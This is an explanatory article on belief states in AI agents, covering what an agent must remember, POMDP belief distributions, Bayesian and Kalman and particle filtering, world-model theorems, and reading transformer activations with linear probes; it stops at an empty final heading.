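# Belief states in agents: what they must encode, how observations update them, and how people can read them

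## What is an agent's belief state?

In artificial intelligence, an agent's belief state is all the information the agent has kept from its past and can use to choose what to do. A delivery robot may store which room it left a parcel in, while a program that buys household goods may store little more than an average price. Belief states matter when an agent can observe only part of its surroundings, because it must then act using only what it currently observes and what it can recover from memory. A designer decides what a hand-built agent keeps, but training determines what a neural network keeps, so people who want to check the network's decisions have to find out afterwards what it kept and in what form.

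### Percepts, commands and history

In *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents* (3rd edition, 2023, section "Agents and Environments"), Poole and Mackworth define an agent as anything that acts in an environment, such as a person, a worm, a lamp, a corporation or a trading program. An agent consists of a body and a controller. The body's sensors turn stimuli from the environment, such as light, sound, typed words or the contents of a web page, into percepts and pass these to the controller. The controller sends commands back to the body, whose actuators (a robot's motors, for instance) turn them into actions. A percept can be as raw as a grid of pixel brightnesses or as processed as the positions of bright orange dots. Many authors call percepts "observations".

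A controller's sensors are noisy, and even a perfect reading may fit several different situations. Its commands may not be carried out exactly, or at all. A robot commanded to travel east at one metre per second will go roughly east at roughly that speed. A program may order 12 rolls of toilet paper at $2.10 and get none, because the shop has sold out or the price has changed. The controller therefore has a record of what it perceived and commanded, but no direct record of what happened.

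That record is the agent's history. Time runs in steps, and the history at time *t* contains every percept up to and including *t* and every command before *t*. Poole and Mackworth define a "transduction" as a rule that assigns a command to every possible history. This is a very general description of an agent, since its only restriction is that a command cannot depend on future percepts.

No agent can directly run a rule that takes its whole history as input at every step, because the history grows without end and the agent's controller has limited memory and computing power. At any moment, the controller has only its current percept and whatever it stored earlier. The stored part is the belief state, and anything from the past that is missing from it cannot affect what the agent does next.

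So a controller faces two decisions at each step, which Poole and Mackworth (2023), in the lecture slides *Agent architectures and hierarchical control*, put as what to do and what to remember. A function answers each of them:

remember(belief state, percept) = next belief state

command(belief state, percept) = command

At each step, both functions take the new percept and the belief state that *remember* produced at the previous step. Past commands are part of the history, but *remember* does not need them as an input, because it can compute the latest command from the belief state and percept it already receives, then store it. If the number of possible belief states is finite, the controller is a finite state machine. If the number is unbounded, the controller can compute anything that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute.

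### An agent that buys toilet paper

The textbook's running example is an agent that keeps a household supplied. Its percepts each day are the price of toilet paper and the number of rolls in stock, and its command is the number of rolls to order. It orders four dozen if fewer than five dozen are left and the price is below 90% of the average over the last 20 days. If those conditions aren't both met, it orders one dozen when fewer than a dozen are left, and otherwise nothing.

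The stock figure arrives fresh every day and needs no memory. The average does. One way to maintain it is to store the last 20 prices and, when a new one arrives, to compute

average ← average + (new price − oldest price) / 20

and then discard the oldest price. This follows the rule exactly, once the first 20 days are over. A simpler controller stores only the average and lets it stand in for the oldest price:

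average ← average + (new price − average) / 20

The belief state has shrunk from 20 prices to one number. It no longer contains the individual prices or their dates, and the number is no longer a 20-day average. The book's appendix *Rolling Average* shows that old prices never drop out completely under the second formula. Each price's weight falls by 5% every day, so a price from 20 days ago still has about 36% of the weight of today's.

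The loss can change what the agent buys. Suppose the price has been $3.00 for months, then falls to $2.00 and stays there. After 20 days, the first controller's average is exactly $2.00 and its threshold for a bulk order is $1.80, so it treats $2.00 as the ordinary price. The second controller's average is still about $2.36 and its threshold about $2.12, so it keeps placing bulk orders whenever stock falls below five dozen. It stops after 30 days at the new price, while the first controller stops after 16. In the book's first edition, *The Agent Function* described the one-number controller as "not sensitive" to what happened 20 days earlier. The third edition has "not as sensitive", which is the better description.

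The second controller is still a reasonable design. Grocery prices tend to drift upwards, as the appendix points out, and when they do, recent prices are the better guide to the current one. The first controller's average also jumps on the day an unusual price leaves the 20-day window, even if nothing has changed in the shop. The one-number update has long been the basis of a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward.

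The 90% threshold and the order sizes are not in this agent's belief state. They did not come from its history; the designer wrote them into the *command* function. An agent can therefore act on knowledge that its belief state does not contain.

### What a belief state can hold

A running average is a very small belief state, and the textbook lists a wide range of others. An agent that follows a fixed sequence of instructions may keep only a counter that marks its place, or a list of the actions still to carry out, and store nothing about its surroundings. A delivery robot may keep specific facts, such as where it put down the parcel when it went to look for a key, and where it has already looked. Poole and Mackworth advise keeping what the agent might need later, if it is reasonably stable and the agent cannot simply observe it when needed.

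A belief state may also contain a model of the environment state, which is the actual condition of the world at that moment. The model can be partial, and it can consist of one best guess or a probability for each possible condition. Alternatively, the agent can store a description of how the world changes (its dynamics) along with some recent percepts, and infer the present state from these when it needs to. This takes more computation when the agent acts, but the agent doesn't have to keep its conclusions up to date. An internal representation of how the environment is and how it changes is called a world model.

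The third edition includes an entry that the first edition lacked, the Q-function, which estimates how good each action is in each environment state but doesn't record why. The last entry covers the agent's desires, the goals it has yet to achieve, and its intentions (the steps it means to take towards those goals). The controller removes goals once the agent has achieved them and replaces intentions with better ones.

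Several of these are not beliefs in the everyday sense. A counter at step 14 is neither true nor false of the world, and an intention concerns what the agent will do. Poole and Mackworth acknowledge that theirs is "a very general notion of belief", and in the first edition they mention narrower notions they sometimes use instead, such as an agent's belief about what is true in the world.

### The broad sense and the strict sense

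In research on planning under uncertainty, "belief state" has a narrower standard meaning. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) considers a robot that uses a map to find its way around a large office building. Its movements sometimes fail, and it sometimes mistakes a T-junction for an L-junction. At some point, the evidence may suggest that it is almost certainly in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with a small chance that it is on the fifth.

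Kaelbling and colleagues define a belief state as a probability distribution over the possible states of the world. For a robot unsure which floor it is on, that might be 0.48 for the fourth floor, 0.47 for the seventh and 0.05 for the fifth. They use a distribution because an agent that is lost has to act differently from one that knows where it is, so its memory has to record how uncertain it is. They allow that storing only the most probable location is sometimes enough. But a robot that stored only "fourth floor, northeast corner" would lose the fact that the seventh floor is nearly as likely, and would have no reason to stop and read a sign on the wall.

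Their agent has two parts, much like Poole and Mackworth's controller. The "state estimator" corresponds to *remember*. It uses the rules of probability to compute a new distribution from the old distribution, the last action and the new observation. The "policy" corresponds to *command* and chooses an action based on the new distribution.

From here on, "belief state" is used in the broad sense to mean everything the agent has kept from its history and can use. "Belief distribution" is used for the strict sense, a probability for each possible condition of the environment, given the history. A belief state may contain a belief distribution, among other things. The toilet-paper agent has a belief state but no belief distribution, because its one number is not a probability. Much of the technical literature uses "belief state" only in the strict sense, and a finding about one sense does not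 necessarily apply to the other.

### Neural networks and linear probes

Many current agents run on large language models. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, it predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the book's example, a model given "so long and thanks for" returns a probability of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", and so on through its vocabulary. To produce text, a program draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text so far and runs the model again. The text so far is called the context, and the context window is how much of it the model can take in at once, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens or more. The context includes both the model's input and its own earlier output, so it resembles a history, with percepts and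 commands in one sequence.

A model contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights are set during training and normally stay fixed while the model runs; large models have billions of them. The model computes the activations from its input, so they change with every input. In the controller's terms, the weights implement *remember* and *command*, and the activations can carry a belief state. This division is less clear for an agent that keeps learning as it acts, because its weights change with its experience and become part of what it has kept.

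Older language models were often recurrent networks, which follow the pattern of *remember* literally. They read one word at a time and update a single memory state. Millière (2025), in *Transformers*, calls this state a bottleneck because everything relevant from the past has to fit into it. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, avoids this bottleneck through a mechanism called attention, which lets the computation at each token draw directly on earlier tokens in the context window. The design doesn't require a transformer to compress its past into a compact summary, so researchers have to check whether it does.

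Researchers usually look for a transformer's belief state in its residual stream. A transformer is a stack of layers, commonly 12 to 96 and sometimes more. In the transformer chapter of an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe the residual stream as a single vector, or list of numbers, at each token's position. It starts as a vector that represents the token. The components of each layer then read from the stream, compute something and add the result back in. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) express the stream at any layer as the sum of the starting vector and everything the components have added up to that point.

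Researchers often read such vectors with a linear probe. Suppose that someone wants to know whether a network that steers the office robot keeps track of the floor. They run the network many times, record the activations *h* at some layer, and note the true floor each time. Then they fit a matrix *W* and a vector *b* so that

prediction = *g*(*Wh* + *b*)

comes as close as possible to the true answers, and they test the result on runs that played no part in the fitting. Here *g* does nothing when the target is a quantity, such as a distance; when the target is a category, such as a floor, it turns the scores into probabilities. The network's own weights stay as they were.

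The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces probing to work in 2015 by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers to predict grammatical and other properties of words from their vectors. Alain and Bengio introduced the name "linear classifier probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They found that linear probes were better at separating the categories a network was learning when applied to deeper layers.

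The probe is linear because a more elaborate one might compute the floor itself from other information in the activations, and its success would then reveal little about what the network had computed. A linear probe may fail even though the information is there, in a form that no linear map can extract. Success on fresh data shows that someone can read the property off the activations, but not that the network uses it. Barez and colleagues caution that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses.

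## What must a belief state encode for the agent to act well?

Anyone who fits a probe has to choose what to look for, so it helps to know what information an agent needs to keep. The exact answer is known for one well-studied class of problems, but many agents need less than it specifies.

### The classical answer

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes an agent that acts in a world it can see only in part. Kaelbling and colleagues define it by six items:

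- *S*, a finite set of environment states
- *A*, a finite set of actions
- *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*
- *R*(*s*, *a*), the expected reward for taking action *a* in state *s*
- *Ω*, a finite set of observations
- *O*(*s′*, *a*, *o*), the probability of observing *o* after action *a* has led to state *s′*

"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. The agent tries to maximize its expected total reward, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count less.

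The classical result is that the belief distribution is sufficient for acting optimally, so an agent can discard the rest of its history. Work on the problem goes back at least to *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965).

The argument is short. Suppose the agent has belief distribution *b* and is considering a plan *p*, which consists of a first action, a second action for each observation that might follow, and so on. If the agent knew that the state was *s*, the Markov property would let it compute the plan's expected reward, *V*ₚ(*s*), from *s* alone. It doesn't know the state, so it weights each possibility by its probability:

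*V*ₚ(*b*) = Σₛ *b*(*s*) *V*ₚ(*s*)

The history affects this sum only through *b*, so two histories that lead to the same *b* give every plan the same value, and the agent loses nothing by treating them alike. This remains true at later steps because the next belief distribution depends only on *b*, the action and the new observation.

With a fixed number of steps left, the best achievable value is the largest of these sums over all plans. Each sum is a straight line or flat plane when plotted against *b*, so the largest sums form a surface of flat pieces that bends upwards towards the edges. Smallwood and Sondik proved this in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973). Because of this shape, information never has negative value to the agent, and it may be worth giving up some reward to get it.

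In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent faces two closed doors, one of which hides a tiger. The reward is 10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening. When the agent listens, it hears a growl from the correct side 85% of the time. After one growl from the left, the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85. An agent that kept only its best guess would now open the right-hand door, for an average reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. The best policy is to listen until the agent has heard two more growls from one side than from the other. The tiger is then on that side with probability 0.97, and opening the other door gives an average reward of 6.7.

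The result assumes a "complete and correct" model of the world, with a fixed list of states and the right starting probabilities. The designer builds this model into the *remember* and *command* functions, so it is not part of the belief distribution. If the model is wrong, an agent can follow every rule of probability and still end up with a distribution that doesn't match the world. Sinha and Mahajan (2024) add two practical objections in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*. Keeping the distribution up to date takes a lot of computation, which is a problem for the small processors inside robots, and an agent that is still learning how its world works has no model to compute the distribution from.

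### One bit in a T-maze

A T-maze, a standard test of memory, shows how much of the belief distribution an agent can do without. The agent starts at the foot of the T, where an arrow, visible only from there, points left or right. It then walks along a corridor of ten identical squares to a junction and turns. A reward of 1 is equally likely to be at the end of the left or right arm.

An agent without memory finds the reward half the time, because the junction looks the same whichever way the arrow pointed. Choosing a turn at random does no better. Remembering the last five percepts doesn't help either, because by the time the agent reaches the junction, all five show the corridor or the junction. An agent that remembers one bit, whether the arrow pointed left or right, can find the reward as often as the arrow is correct, whether that is always or 80% of the time.

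No agent can do better than that, however much it remembers. The full belief distribution assigns a probability to every combination of the agent's position and the reward's side, which makes 24 numbers for the start, the ten squares and the junction. At the junction it assigns 0.8 to the side the arrow indicated and 0.2 to the other, so an agent that tracks the full distribution turns the way the arrow pointed. The one-bit agent makes the same turn without storing its position or the 0.8. A probe of its memory would therefore not find the 0.8, even though the agent acts optimally.

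The 0.8 matters once a decision depends on it. Suppose a wrong turn now gives a reward of −9, and the agent may stop at the junction for a reward of 0. Some arrows are bold (correct 95% of the time) and others are faint (correct 80% of the time). Following a bold arrow gives an average reward of 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5, and following a faint one gives 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so the agent should stop when the arrow is faint. It now needs a memory with three values, "left", "right" and "stop", but it still doesn't need to remember which way a faint arrow pointed.

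### Three standards of sufficiency

Whether a summary of the history is sufficient depends on what the agent needs it for. Researchers use at least three standards, and a small change to the maze shows how they differ. In this version, the arrow is correct 80% of the time and is randomly red or blue. The wall at the junction has the same colour as the arrow, but the colour does not affect the reward.

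| The summary must be enough to | What the agent keeps in the corridor | Number of possible summaries |
|---|---|---|
| predict all future observations | arrow, colour, position | 40 |
| predict reward and the next summary | arrow, position | 20 |
| choose the best action | arrow | 2 |

*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) defines the first and strictest standard by grouping histories. Two histories belong to the same group if they give the same probabilities for all future observations under every sequence of actions the agent might take next. Reinforcement-learning researchers build "predictive state representations" on this idea, and physicists who study the structure of random processes call the groups "causal states".

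These groups are defined only by observations, so there can be far fewer of them than hidden states. Suppose an agent turns over the cards of a shuffled deck one at a time and sees only whether each is red or black. The deck has 52! possible orders, a number with 68 digits. To predict the remaining colours, the agent needs to know only how many red and black cards it has seen, and there are 729 possible pairs of counts.

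Sinha and Mahajan set out the second standard. They use "information state" for a summary that meets two conditions:

1. The summary and the next action determine the expected reward, so that the full history would not improve the estimate.
2. The summary and the next action also determine the probability of each possible next summary.

An information state is a summary of an agent's history that is enough to predict, for each action, the expected reward and the next summary. An agent that chooses its actions from this summary alone can do as well as one that uses its whole history. The belief distribution is an information state, but in some problems a smaller summary is too. For example, an agent in a maze can forget a colour it has seen if the colour never affects a reward, but it has to keep track of its position to predict when it will reach a junction.

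Few practical summaries meet the conditions exactly. In 2022, Subramanian and colleagues published a theory of approximate information states, which are summaries that nearly meet them. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) covers agents that guard against the worst outcome instead of averaging over outcomes, and proves that such an agent loses only a bounded amount of performance by using an approximate summary.

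The third standard requires only that the agent choose well. A belief state that encodes only the arrow meets it, because the agent can tell from its current percept whether it has reached the junction. That belief state fails the second standard, so the two conditions are sufficient for good action but not necessary.

Kaelbling and colleagues reach the third standard in the tiger problem, where they convert the best policy into a "plan graph". Each node names an action, each observation leads to another node, and the agent remembers only which node it is at. In effect, it counts how many more growls it has heard from one side than from the other. If listening is right only 65% of the time instead of 85%, the agent needs a lead of five before it opens a door, so noisier observations require more memory. Kaelbling and colleagues know of no way to bound the size of the graph in advance. They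 also had to solve the problem in terms of belief distributions before they could extract the graph, so working out what an agent can safely forget may take more information than the agent will need afterwards.

### When the agent does not know the rules

The classical result assumes that the agent knows the rules *T*, *O* and *R*. When it doesn't know one of them, the usual remedy is to treat that rule as a hidden part of the environment state. The belief distribution then covers the rule as well as the current situation, and the classical argument applies to the enlarged problem.

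Suppose the agent in the maze doesn't know who paints the arrows. An honest painter is right 80% of the time and a contrary one 20% of the time. The same painter does every run, and the agent at first thinks the two equally likely. The arrow is useless on the first run, since it is right with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. After turning, the agent learns which side the reward was on. If the arrow was right, the probability that the painter is honest rises to 0.8, and the next arrow is right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the second arrow is also right, the painter is honest with probability 0.94, and the third arrow is right with probability 0.76.

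Besides the bit that recorded the arrow, the agent now needs something that lasts from run to run, such as the number of correct arrows so far minus the number of wrong ones. Sinha and Mahajan note that some researchers split an agent's state in the same way, into a "situational" part about its current circumstances and an "epistemic" part about how the environment works. A trained network can store rules that held throughout training in its weights, but it has to use its context to work out a rule that changes between runs.

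The problem is much larger when the agent is uncertain about the rules of its environment. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities, and if each can take any value between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many possible environments. The agent also can't learn that a possibility is true if it ruled it out at the start. If it considers only painters who never change their habits, it gives zero probability to a painter who is honest on weekdays and contrary at weekends, and no amount of evidence will raise that probability.

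### Does a capable agent need a world model?

The one-bit agent succeeds without representing the maze, but its task is very narrow. Many researchers have suspected that agents with broader abilities need a world model.

Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970) was an early attempt to prove something of this kind. It is usually interpreted to mean that any agent able to control a system must in some sense be a model of that system. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object that the theorem establishes much less. Under several strong assumptions, it shows that an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, one that always gives the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby interpret this policy as the model, with each state represented by the action taken in it. But the policy may assign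 the same action to every state. For example, if the best way to control the temperature of a very cold building were to leave the heater on permanently, that constant policy would count as a model of the building.

Richens and colleagues prove a more informative theorem. They use "world model" to mean an approximation of the transition probabilities *T*. Other researchers use the term for a representation of the current state or for a system that generates video. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term's meaning "surprisingly ambiguous".

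The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and rules that don't change, where the agent can get from any state to any other and always sees which state it is in. The agent receives a goal and acts on it deterministically. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, such as reaching a certain state and then taking a certain action there, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best achievable chance. Someone who can observe only which actions the agent chooses for which goals can then estimate every transition probability *P* with an error of at most

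√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 if *n* is 101 and 0.02 if *n* is 1,001. With *δ* = 0.9, the agent may achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but the error is still at most 0.07 if *n* is 1,001. The bound is less informative about rare events. An error of 0.02 makes little difference to a probability of 0.5, but it could reduce a probability of 0.01 to zero, so an agent can meet the conditions without having learned about such rare events.

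The proof relies on giving the agent a choice. Suppose a fire door opens on 70% of pushes, and the questioner wants to learn this from the office robot's behaviour. The robot's goal is to push the door 100 times and have it open either at most *r* times or more than *r* times, and the questioner words the goal so that the robot's first action commits it to one of these. An optimal robot will choose "more than *r*" when *r* is below 70, and "at most *r*" when *r* is 70 or higher. The questioner raises *r* step by step, sees where the robot switches, and divides that value by 100 to estimate the probability. A less than optimal robot may switch a little early or late, which causes the error in the estimate.

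Short-sighted agents are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only goals that its next action can achieve, an observer can't infer limits on any transition probability from its choices, even if they are all optimal. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

The premise is demanding, since few real agents would perform near their best on goals about counting door openings. But the method may work even when agents fail at some goals. Richens and colleagues tested it on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that failed completely at some goals, violating the theorem's assumption. The average error was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem would predict.

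The theorem concerns what an agent's policy contains, and Richens and colleagues point out that it doesn't show that the agent uses a world model to plan. The theorem also has little bearing on the belief state. In an environment the agent sees completely, each percept gives the current state, so there is no hidden state to track. The questioner recovers knowledge of the rules, which can be built into the agent's *command* function.

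Richens and colleagues left open whether the result extends to hidden states. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that it does, and also covers agents that choose at random, provided *δ* is below one half. At one half, an agent could pick between the two options by coin toss every time, and its choices would reveal nothing.

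But Cifuentes adds several qualifications that weaken the result considerably. The goals refer to the true hidden states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals refer to observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. In the proof, the agent's first action commits it to one option, and after that, moving at random is an optimal way to pursue the goals. This works only because the agent has unlimited time, and Cifuentes warns that the theorem might fail if delay were penalized. An agent that moves at random ignores its observations, so it needs no belief distribution. The extended theorem therefore shows that such an agent must have information about the rules of a hidden world, but not that it must track that world's state.

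### The smallest model depends on its use

Rosas and colleagues study world models from the perspective of someone who wants to test an AI agent in a simulated world before releasing it, and ask how small the simulation can be. It only has to reproduce the agent's "interface", the probability of each sequence of observations and rewards given each sequence of actions. A test of a simple robot, for example, doesn't need the quantum physics of the whole planet. If two simulations produce the same interface, no agent can tell them apart, however intelligent it is.

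Many models can produce the same interface, including one that stores the entire history. A tester can shrink a model by merging states that behave identically, but the result may depend on the starting model and isn't always the smallest possible. Allowing negative "probabilities" for the hidden states can make models smaller still. The probabilities of the observations remain correct, but nobody can sample from a negative probability, so the tester can no longer follow the simulated world from one state to the next. Rosas and colleagues conclude that a model's efficiency trades off against how well people can interpret it.

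The trade-off is milder for models whose states contain only information from the past, which include any model an agent could update as it goes. These models have a unique smallest version, the "ε-transducer", whose states are groups of histories that lead to the same predictions. Suppose one agent explains its observations by a tiger behind a door and another by a loudspeaker. If both predict correctly, merging equivalent states reduces both models to the same ε-transducer, so we can't tell from their predictions alone which hidden world each agent assumes.

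A tester may also want to trace a bad outcome back to its causes, which requires a model that can run backwards. Only some models can do this, and the smallest predictive model is not always one of them. According to Rosas and colleagues, no single model is best for every purpose.

In *Agents Modeling the World*, a section of an earlier edition of their textbook, Poole and Mackworth call a control problem separable if the agent loses nothing by splitting it into two stages, working out the best world model before considering which action to take. They write that most control problems are not separable, and that there is usually no best model independent of what the agent will do with it.

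In the classical result, the agent computes its belief distribution without considering rewards. A full distribution over the right states works for any reward that depends on those states, but it is often too large to compute or store. If the agent keeps something smaller, such as one best guess or one bit, the reward determines which information it can safely discard. In the maze with coloured arrows, remembering only the direction is ideal if the agent is rewarded for turning the correct way, but useless if it is rewarded for naming the colour of the junction wall before reaching it.

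## How do observations update a belief state?

An agent can update its belief state using its observations and its model of how the world changes. An agent that relies on only one makes characteristic mistakes.

### Dead reckoning and pure reaction

A robot that ignores its percepts can still estimate where it is. It starts from a known position and uses its model to work out where each command should have taken it. Poole and Mackworth call this dead reckoning in *Acting with Reasoning*, a section from an earlier edition of their textbook. They point out that the errors accumulate because wheels slip, have slightly the wrong diameter and take time to speed up.

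Suppose a robot's wheels are 1% larger than its designer thought. Its estimate of how far it has travelled will be wrong by 1 metre after 100 metres and by 10 metres after a kilometre. Random slips partly cancel out, so the error they cause grows more slowly. If each metre adds an error of about 5 centimetres in either direction, the total is typically about 50 centimetres after 100 metres and 1.6 metres after a kilometre. In both cases the uncertainty keeps growing because the robot never compares its estimate with the world.

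A purely reactive agent chooses each command from the current percept and stores nothing, so it has no estimate that could drift. But an office robot of this kind has to do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. Kaelbling and colleagues note that such agents tend to get trapped in loops. Some randomness in their choices helps them escape, but it gives them no information about their location.

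Most practical agents combine the two sources. A robot with a camera can use its predicted position to work out where a door frame should appear in the image, look for it near there, and then correct the prediction based on where the door frame actually appears. If the agent has a model of the errors in both its movements and its sensors, it can do this by filtering, which uses probability theory to determine how far to trust each.

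### Predict and correct

Filtering computes a new belief distribution *b′* from the old distribution *b*, the last action *a* and the new observation *o*, using a POMDP's transition probabilities *T* and observation probabilities *O*. Kaelbling and colleagues write this as one formula, but it is easier to follow as two steps.

The first step predicts the effect of the action:

*b̄*(*s′*) = Σₛ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) *b*(*s*)

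For each state *s′*, the agent considers every state *s* it might have been in. It multiplies the probability that it was in *s* by the probability that the action led from *s* to *s′*, and adds up the products.

The second step corrects the prediction using Bayes' rule:

*b′*(*s′*) = *O*(*s′*, *a*, *o*) *b̄*(*s′*) / Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*)

The agent multiplies the predicted probability of each state by the probability of getting this observation in that state. It then divides each product by the total of all the products, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. That total, Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*), is the probability the agent would have assigned to the observation just before making it.

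*Algorithms for Monitoring and Smoothing*, another section of the textbook, derives the same rule for an agent that observes but doesn't act. The first step relies on the Markov property. The second step assumes that the observation depends only on the new state and the action; otherwise, that step would need earlier observations too. If both assumptions hold, the agent gets exactly the distribution it would compute from its whole history.

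Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a row of four squares. The third square is the goal, which the robot recognizes when it gets there, and the other three look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. If the robot tries to move past either end of the row, it stays where it is.

The robot is equally likely to start in any of the three ordinary squares. When it moves east, the predict step gives the four squares probabilities of 0.07, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.30. The robot doesn't see the goal, so the correct step sets the third square's probability to zero and rescales the others to 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, those three probabilities are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. Although the robot has seen nothing distinctive, it is now fairly sure that it is in the last square, because it would probably have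 reached the goal by now if it had started in either of the first two.

### The tiger problem

In the tiger problem, listening doesn't move the tiger, so the predict step changes nothing. The agent starts with a probability of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left. Listening is right 85% of the time, so after a growl from the left the probability is

0.5 × 0.85 / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.85

and after a second growl from the left it is

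0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.97

If the second growl comes from the right instead, the two products are equal and the probability returns to 0.5.

The pattern is clearer in terms of odds, the probability of "left" divided by the probability of "right". Each growl from the left multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and each growl from the right divides them by the same number. The order of the growls makes no difference, so a count is enough for the plan graph.

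With only one step left, the agent should open the right-hand door if the probability is above 0.90, and otherwise take the −1 for listening. Now suppose that the probability is 0.85 and the agent has two steps left. If it listens, it has a 74.5% chance of hearing the tiger on the left again and can then open the right-hand door for an average of 6.7. Otherwise it is back at 0.5, where opening a door would be worth −45 on average, so it should use its last step to listen again. Listening first is therefore worth

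−1 + 0.745 × 6.7 + 0.255 × (−1) = 3.7

which is far better than the −6.5 for opening the door at once. The second growl is valuable because the agent's next action depends on it.

After the agent opens a door, the tiger is placed at random behind one of the two doors. The predict step then resets the probability that the tiger is behind each door to 0.5, and the agent's earlier observations no longer help it locate the tiger.

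A less drastic change makes old evidence gradually lose its value. Suppose the tiger changes doors with probability 0.1 between one sound and the next. After one growl from the left, the predict step lowers the probability from 0.85 to

0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.78

A second growl from the left raises the probability of "left" only to 0.95, instead of 0.97. If the second growl comes from the right, the probability falls to 0.38, not 0.5, because the more recent growl counts for more. However many growls the agent hears from the left, the probability never rises above 0.98. If the agent then stops listening, it drifts back from 0.98 towards 0.5 and reaches 0.55 after ten steps.

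Counting growls is no longer enough, because their order now matters. The agent may also want to know where the tiger was earlier. Filtering gives only the probability of the present state; estimating past states using later observations as well is a separate calculation called smoothing. If the agent hears a growl from the left and then one from the right, smoothing lowers the probability that the tiger was on the left at the first growl from 0.85 to 0.62. An agent that has kept only its current distribution can't do this calculation.

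### When the exact sum is too costly

With *n* states, the predict step can take *n*² multiplications. This is trivial for two doors, but an agent that tracks 30 lights, each on or off, has more than a billion states. For that many states, designers use an approximation or a model with a special structure.

The best-known special case is the Kalman filter, from Kalman's *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems* (1960). According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, its main assumptions are that the state consists of real numbers, such as positions and speeds, and that the noise is Gaussian, meaning that errors follow a bell curve. The state must also change linearly, and the readings must depend linearly on the state. Under these assumptions, the belief distribution is always a bell curve, so the agent needs to store only its centre and spread.

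For a robot in a corridor, the correct step is

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (reading − prediction)

*K* = variance of prediction / (variance of prediction + variance of sensor)

where the variance is the square of the typical error. Suppose the robot predicts that it is 11 metres along the corridor, with a variance of 4, and a sensor with a variance of 1 gives 12 metres. *K* is 0.8, so the new estimate is 11.8 metres, and the variance falls to 0.8. The toilet-paper agent's one-number average has the same form, with *K* fixed at 1/20. A Kalman filter recalculates *K* at every step, so it relies more on the sensor when its own prediction is uncertain.

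The filter can fail when a belief has several peaks, because a bell curve has only one. Kaelbling and colleagues reject it for this reason for their office robot, whose distribution has peaks at the fourth and seventh floors. The matching bell curve peaks at about 5.5, between the fifth and sixth floors, where the robot almost certainly is not. Another weakness is that the variance depends on the assumed noise and not on the readings. If a reading is 50 metres from the prediction, the estimate moves, but the calculated uncertainty is the same as if the two had agreed.

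A particle filter can represent a distribution of any shape. It keeps a large number of guesses about the state, the particles, and does three things at each step:

1. It moves each particle at random, according to *T*.
2. It weights each particle by the probability of the observation in that particle's state.
3. It draws a new set of particles, choosing those with large weights more often.

In the tiger problem, 1,000 particles might start with 500 on each side. After a growl from the left, about 850 of the new set will be on the left. The method needs a model it can simulate and enough particles to cover the states that matter. A state with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of getting none of the 1,000 particles, and the filter then treats it as impossible. Designers sometimes add a few random particles at each step to guard against this.

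The main difficulty is the number of variables. *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* (2017), a review of how scientists combine models with measurements of the Earth, describes how one particle can end up with nearly all the weight. *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited* (2008) calls the consequences "disastrous" because the surviving particles usually lie too close to the latest data and give a false impression of certainty. Drawing new particles helps, but often not enough.

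*How to avoid the curse of dimensionality* (2017) calculates that the time the weights in a particle filter take to degenerate is proportional to the logarithm of the number of particles, divided by the number of dimensions. Doubling the dimensions therefore halves the time, and restoring it requires squaring the number of particles, for example from 1,000 to a million. Some newer filters use each observation to steer the particles instead of weighting them. The designer can also track fewer variables, but must know which ones the agent can do without.

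A designer can also train a recurrent network to do the update, adjusting its weights until it predicts observations well or earns a high reward. This requires no explicit *T* or *O*, but the training must resemble the conditions in which the network will work. If the tigers never moved during training, nothing taught the network to discount old growls, and it may keep relying on them when a tiger moves. The numbers in the network's memory are also unlabeled and need not be probabilities. None is set aside for uncertainty, so a designer can't read it directly, as they could from a Kalman filter's variance.

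### Beliefs held as sentences

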